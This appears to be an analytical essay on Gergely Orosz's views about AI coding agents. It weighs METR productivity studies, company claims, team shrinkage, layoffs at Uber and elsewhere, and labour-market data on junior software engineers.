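Orosz's July 2025 article was based on an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. They spent less time writing code, testing and looking things up, but prompting, waiting and checking the output took more time than they saved.

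Orosz wrongly stated that there were 136 issues and that only some developers had AI tools. In fact, each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers cannot explain the result. He pointed out that the one participant with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was 38% faster, but noted that one person proves little. He also wondered whether waiting for a model breaks the concentration in which engineers do their best work.

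The trial is too old to measure how well current tools work. It is still a problem for anyone who relies on practitioner evidence, as Orosz does, because good engineers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR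 thought the true gain was probably larger than it had measured.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks that AI has made faster, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long and isn't important to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

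Newer models have helped. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others had achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. But the pilot compared two models on a single script, and no team had to review the result.

### The case for speed

Orosz thought that speed with "okay quality" made good business sense for Anthropic. It built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in 10 days, and Microsoft took two to three months to launch its answer. A company that far ahead can release an unpolished product, fix it later and still be ahead. Amazon is in a different position, because customers choose its cloud largely for its reliability.

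There is outside evidence that Anthropic is moving faster. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

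Other companies claim to have avoided the trade-off. The investor Tomasz Tunguz collected several such reports, including one from Nvidia, which said its 30,000 developers were committing three times as much code with no rise in bug rates. Replit, which sells an AI coding product, reported triple the output per engineer while review times and incidents stayed flat. Both companies profit from AI, but if their figures are right, a well-run team can remove the bottleneck.

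Shopify's experience shows why a company might pay for tools before they work well. In 2021 its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, heard that GitHub was developing Copilot and asked for access. GitHub was not selling it yet, so Thawar offered feedback in return for being able to roll it out across the company. By Orosz's account, Shopify got the tool about a year early, put up with its faults and kept adopting new tools in the same way. He thinks this put Shopify a few months ahead of competitors, perhaps six. Nobody has measured that lead, but a few months could justify a technology company spending a lot on wasted tokens.

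The executives who set usage targets also had a reason. At a dinner in Amsterdam before Opus 4.5 came out, a technology chief at a Dutch online retailer complained to Orosz that his engineers hardly used the AI tools they had subscriptions to. The engineers had found the tools only mildly useful on existing code, and at the time they were right. But engineers who had made up their minds in 2025 might not have noticed when the tools improved. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave staff a week to start using the tools and then fired an engineer. Such pressure may get people to open the tool, but it doesn't teach them when to use it, and a usage target kept long enough leads to tokenmaxxing.

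According to an unofficial summary of the June keynote, *The state of AI and software engineering in mid-2026*, Orosz advised engineers to keep using agents, but only as much as they could review or verify in a day. He also told them to put some of that effort into removing technical debt, which agents have made easy to clear. An engineer at a start-up could do this right away, but one whose manager ranks the team by token use would be taking a risk.

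## Whether AI replaces software engineers

Orosz advises engineers to use agents only as far as they can check the agents' work, which assumes that companies will still need engineers to do the checking. He thinks they will, because AI can do most of the typing but not the whole job. When the veteran programmer Steve Yegge told him in February 2026 that engineers should stop believing they are special, Orosz objected, "It's not just coding that we do, right?"

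The claim that AI will replace engineers can mean that each product will need fewer of them, that companies will employ fewer in total, or that nobody will need them at all. A company that halves the size of its teams can still employ more engineers if it starts enough new products. Orosz is sure that teams will shrink, but in January 2026 he also forecast that good engineers would become more valuable.

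### Which skills lose value and which gain it

In the January article, Orosz expected prototyping to lose value first, since designers and business staff can now build prototypes themselves with products such as Lovable and Replit. He also expected knowing many programming languages to matter less, because an engineer can ask AI to explain unfamiliar code and add a feature to it. He struggled to imagine start-ups still hiring separate people for the frontend (the part of a system that users see) and the backend (the servers behind it).

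He also expected AI to take over well-defined tickets, the written requests for a bug fix or small feature that many engineers work through. Cursor's team automatically passes every ticket to its agent, and a developer then merges the result or improves it. Orosz thought this would be a major shift for hierarchical companies, where product managers write detailed tickets and developers implement them without asking questions. In most of the work he expected AI to take over, someone has already decided what the software should do, or the engineer's advantage is knowledge that AI can supply.

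Orosz expected skills that involve more judgement to gain value. Companies would want people with the traits of a technical lead, the experienced engineer who plans and checks a team's technical work. Start-ups would expect every engineer to think about the product, and being a solid engineer would count for more than being a "coder". He also thought that more code would bring more problems, that weak engineering practices would start to hurt sooner, and that developers might have a worse work-life balance.

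There is some evidence for each of these drawbacks. At Orosz's February conference, Laura Tacho said that some companies using AI had twice as many customer-facing incidents while others had half as many, and that AI had amplified the state they were already in. Healthy companies might have improved without AI, so her figures don't prove that AI caused the difference. On working hours, Yegge told Orosz that he and friends at start-ups had begun napping during the day, and that a company might get only three productive hours from someone using agents at full speed. His complaint is more believable because he is an enthusiast who built an agent tool.

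In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, Orosz wrote that something valuable suddenly seemed to be slipping away from him. It had taken him years to get good at writing, reading and debugging code, and some of his best memories of building software were of holding several ideas in his head until the program worked. He wondered whether he would feel the same satisfaction once the work was no longer difficult, or whether he might find it in higher-level problems. This loss may affect which engineers want to stay, but it is little evidence of how many companies will employ.

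### Technical leads and smaller teams

On stage that spring, swyx asked Orosz about the popular idea that every engineer is now an engineering manager whose staff are agents. Orosz, who had managed engineers at Uber, rejected it bluntly. According to AI Engineer's transcript, he said that managers deal with conflict and personal problems, become more removed from the product and can wait six months to see the results of a decision. Agents have no personal problems, and the engineer sees their work much sooner.

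Orosz compared directing AI agents to a technical lead's work, and quoted Heinemeier Hansson's image of a "mech suit" that makes the engineer stronger but leaves them in control. The comparison to a technical lead fits the planning and checking well, but it fits less well for mentoring, since directing agents doesn't train colleagues who may one day become leads.

Orosz thinks the software engineer's job was widening before AI. Engineers at venture-funded start-ups had taken over testing and running their own software, and by 2022 some companies were hiring "product engineers", who help decide what to build. AI has sped this up, and employers now expect even engineers early in their careers to plan work and understand the business.

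Meanwhile, teams are getting smaller. An engineering vice-president at John Deere, the tractor maker, told Orosz that its "two-pizza" teams were becoming "one-pizza" teams. *The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (2026), his February issue of six predictions, includes what is almost certainly the same example, quoting an unnamed head of engineering at a 200-year-old agricultural company and describing teams of six to ten people shrinking to three or four. Orosz called smaller teams "a certainty" because around 20 engineering leaders had said that theirs were shrinking.

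The word "certainty" was too strong. In the same issue, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Rajeev Rajan, said that teams using agents were not necessarily getting smaller but were producing more, sometimes two to five times as much. The issue also describes a traditional company with more than 10,000 developers that outsources over half of its development. The company has set up a team to replace the outsourcing with AI tools and some hiring. If it succeeds, its own headcount may rise even as fewer people in total work on its software.

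The other prediction about jobs was about mid-level engineers. Leaders privately told Orosz that these engineers were falling behind, because new graduates got more out of the tools and senior engineers had more experience.

### Khosrowshahi's and Yegge's forecasts

Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi said on a podcast in early 2026 that he could imagine that in perhaps five years he might add agents and buy more Nvidia chips instead of adding engineers. Orosz inferred that by then only heavy users of AI would still have jobs at Uber, though Khosrowshahi had spoken only about adding staff. Fortune (2026) reported Khosrowshahi's broader forecast that within ten years AI could do the work of 70% to 80% of people.

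His account of Uber's hiring plans changed within a year. In December 2025 he said Uber was hiring more engineers because AI had made each one more valuable, according to Slashdot's *Uber is Hiring More Engineers Because AI is Making Them More Valuable*. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported that by August 2026 he expected AI to let the company moderate "some of the headcount additions".

In September Uber cut 3,300 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. In his letter to staff, Khosrowshahi blamed layers of management and tiny teams (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth*). A week later he said that AI was partly behind "real tailwinds" in productivity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Uber's CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price*). He has clearly become less keen to hire, but the cuts are poor evidence that agents can replace engineers,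 because he gave other reasons for them.

Yegge predicted much deeper cuts. In *Steve Yegge on AI Agents and the Future of Software Engineering*, he told Orosz that every company must decide what share of its engineers to dismiss to pay for the others' AI. He put the average at about 50%, because engineers were starting to spend as much on tokens as they earned. He added that half of engineers didn't want to work by prompting and were ready to quit.

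If a company's budget is fixed and AI for each engineer costs a fraction *t* of what the engineer costs, the company can keep 1/(1 + *t*) of its engineers. It keeps half when *t* is 1, which gives Yegge's figure. But in Orosz's spring survey, employers commonly paid $100 to $200 a month for the larger plans. For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, $200 a month is 1.2%, so the company would cut only about one engineer in 84. Heavy users cost far more, and prices may rise, but a $200 bill would have to become about 83 times as large to justify cutting half the engineers. Yegge's calculation also leaves out the possibility that a company earning more from its engineers would raise the budget.

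Yegge doesn't think engineers are unnecessary. He told Orosz that AI is "not a replacement function" but a way to make people better at their jobs, and that companies would take quite some time to trust it to write and release software without a human. He expects small groups of engineers to rival the output of big companies, but doesn't know whether enough new companies will appear to employ everyone who loses a job.

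### What the job market shows

Orosz and Jessica Salmon, an analyst on his team, spent two months collecting data for a three-part series. In the first part, *State of the software engineering job market in 2026*, Orosz cited data from the job tracker TrueUp showing that openings at top-paying companies had risen steadily since March 2023. On the job site Indeed, software vacancies had risen over the previous year in the US and Britain, stayed flat in Canada and fallen in Germany and France.

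The number of software engineers had grown by 36% in two years at Shopify and 29% at Stripe, though growth had since slowed at both. None of this looks like companies replacing their engineers, but the market is recovering from a low point. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Indeed's index of US software job postings stood at 78 in early October, compared with 104 for all jobs, where 100 is the February 2020 level.

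Hiring has shifted towards people who build AI systems. In *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2*, Orosz reported that openings for AI engineers at top companies had grown by 60% in a year, against 7% for software engineers. Recent graduates made up one in ten engineering hires at larger companies in 2025, down from nearly three in ten in 2023. The number of graduates hired has fallen too. *State of Talent Report* (2026), from SignalFire, a venture capital firm whose data Orosz uses, puts the drop at the largest technology companies at roughly 65% since 2019. Some of that drop may have happened before AI coding tools.

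For the last part, *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3*, Orosz spoke to more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. Managers complained that they could not find senior engineers, while experienced engineers complained that nobody answered their applications. The chief executive of one small company said it received about 1,000 applications a day, perhaps two of them relevant, so he mostly ignored them.

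These interviews suggest that Orosz's January forecast about specialists was right about the split between frontend and backend but wrong, so far, about specialisation in general. Demand for frontend and mobile developers has fallen, as he expected. But a London developer who had moved between frontend, backend and internal tools could not get a first interview, and a recruiter at a large cloud company could not fill 20 positions, citing a shortage of specialists in distributed systems.

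Economists have better data on junior workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records of millions of US workers. They found no widespread job losses across the economy, but a growing gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied hiring when firms adopted GitHub Copilot. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives Indeed's figures for job postings in all fields, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet with contrary findings.

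| What the researchers measured | Junior workers | Experienced workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment in AI-exposed jobs, June 2026 | 19% behind less-exposed peers | No comparable gap | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Hiring of software engineers after a firm adopts Copilot | Down about 40% | Unaffected | *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* |
| US job postings in all fields, year to May 2026 | Down 7.5% | Up 14.7% | Indeed, in *The Capability Transfer* |
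| Postings in highly exposed jobs since spring 2022 | Down | Down about as much | Iscenko and Millet, in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* |

The payroll data do not show that AI caused the gap, and *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) described the findings as "Correlations, not causal". The Copilot study offers stronger evidence of causation because it checked whether budget cycles or general hiring freezes could explain the fall. Its 40% figure applies only to firms whose adoption decisions let the researchers isolate Copilot's effect, not to the whole industry.

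Iscenko and Millet's result makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline, since postings peaked months before ChatGPT came out. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. But they studied graduates of every subject, and unemployment figures don't show how many computer science graduates took unrelated jobs, such as shop work.

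Layoffs are a worse guide than hiring. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) examines several layoffs that the press or the company had attributed to AI and finds other explanations. For example, the payments company Block, which cut 4,000 jobs, had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. In New York, where employers must state whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, only one company had said so by late May, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may under-report, but they have readily credited AI elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 21% of executives had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI already in use. Forecasts like Khosrowshahi's can therefore lead companies to cut jobs before the agents are able to do the work.

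On this evidence, Orosz is probably right that many products will need fewer engineers, though he relies on what leaders told him rather than a count of teams. If a typical team shrinks from eight people to four, companies will need twice as many teams to employ the same number of people. Total employment shows no sign yet of collapsing, and the fall in hiring has mostly affected junior engineers. Nobody cited here has shown that companies can do without engineers, and neither Khosrowshahi nor Yegge claims they can.

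### How juniors become experienced

Orosz expects AI to take over the tasks that junior engineers used to learn from, but the skills he expects to become more valuable are mostly learned on the job. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with eight junior and six senior engineers, describes how seniors now give entry-level work to AI instead of to juniors. This saves each company money, but if most companies do it, in ten years few people will have the experience to direct agents. A company that trains juniors may also lose them to one that doesn't.

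Juniors who do get hired may learn less. In an Anthropic trial described in *Vibe Coding* (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about what they had just done. The quiz came immediately afterwards, so the trial didn't measure the effect of months of such work. The lower scores are still worrying for Orosz's argument, which depends on engineers understanding code they did not write. In the conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (2026), Alasdair Allan similarly argued that relying on AI can keep juniors from developing the skills they need to supervise it.

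Orosz says employers expect more seniority from people early in their careers, but this remark doesn't offer a solution. By his own account, he learned to judge code through years of writing it and studying other developers' work. If new graduates do get more out of the tools, as the leaders told him, employers have not rewarded them with jobs.

In the Anthropic trial, five participants who asked the AI follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65% on the quiz, while four who delegated heavily averaged below 40%. These groups are far too small to be conclusive, but a manager could easily try the approach by asking juniors to explain each change before they merge it, though this wouldn't help juniors who can't get hired.
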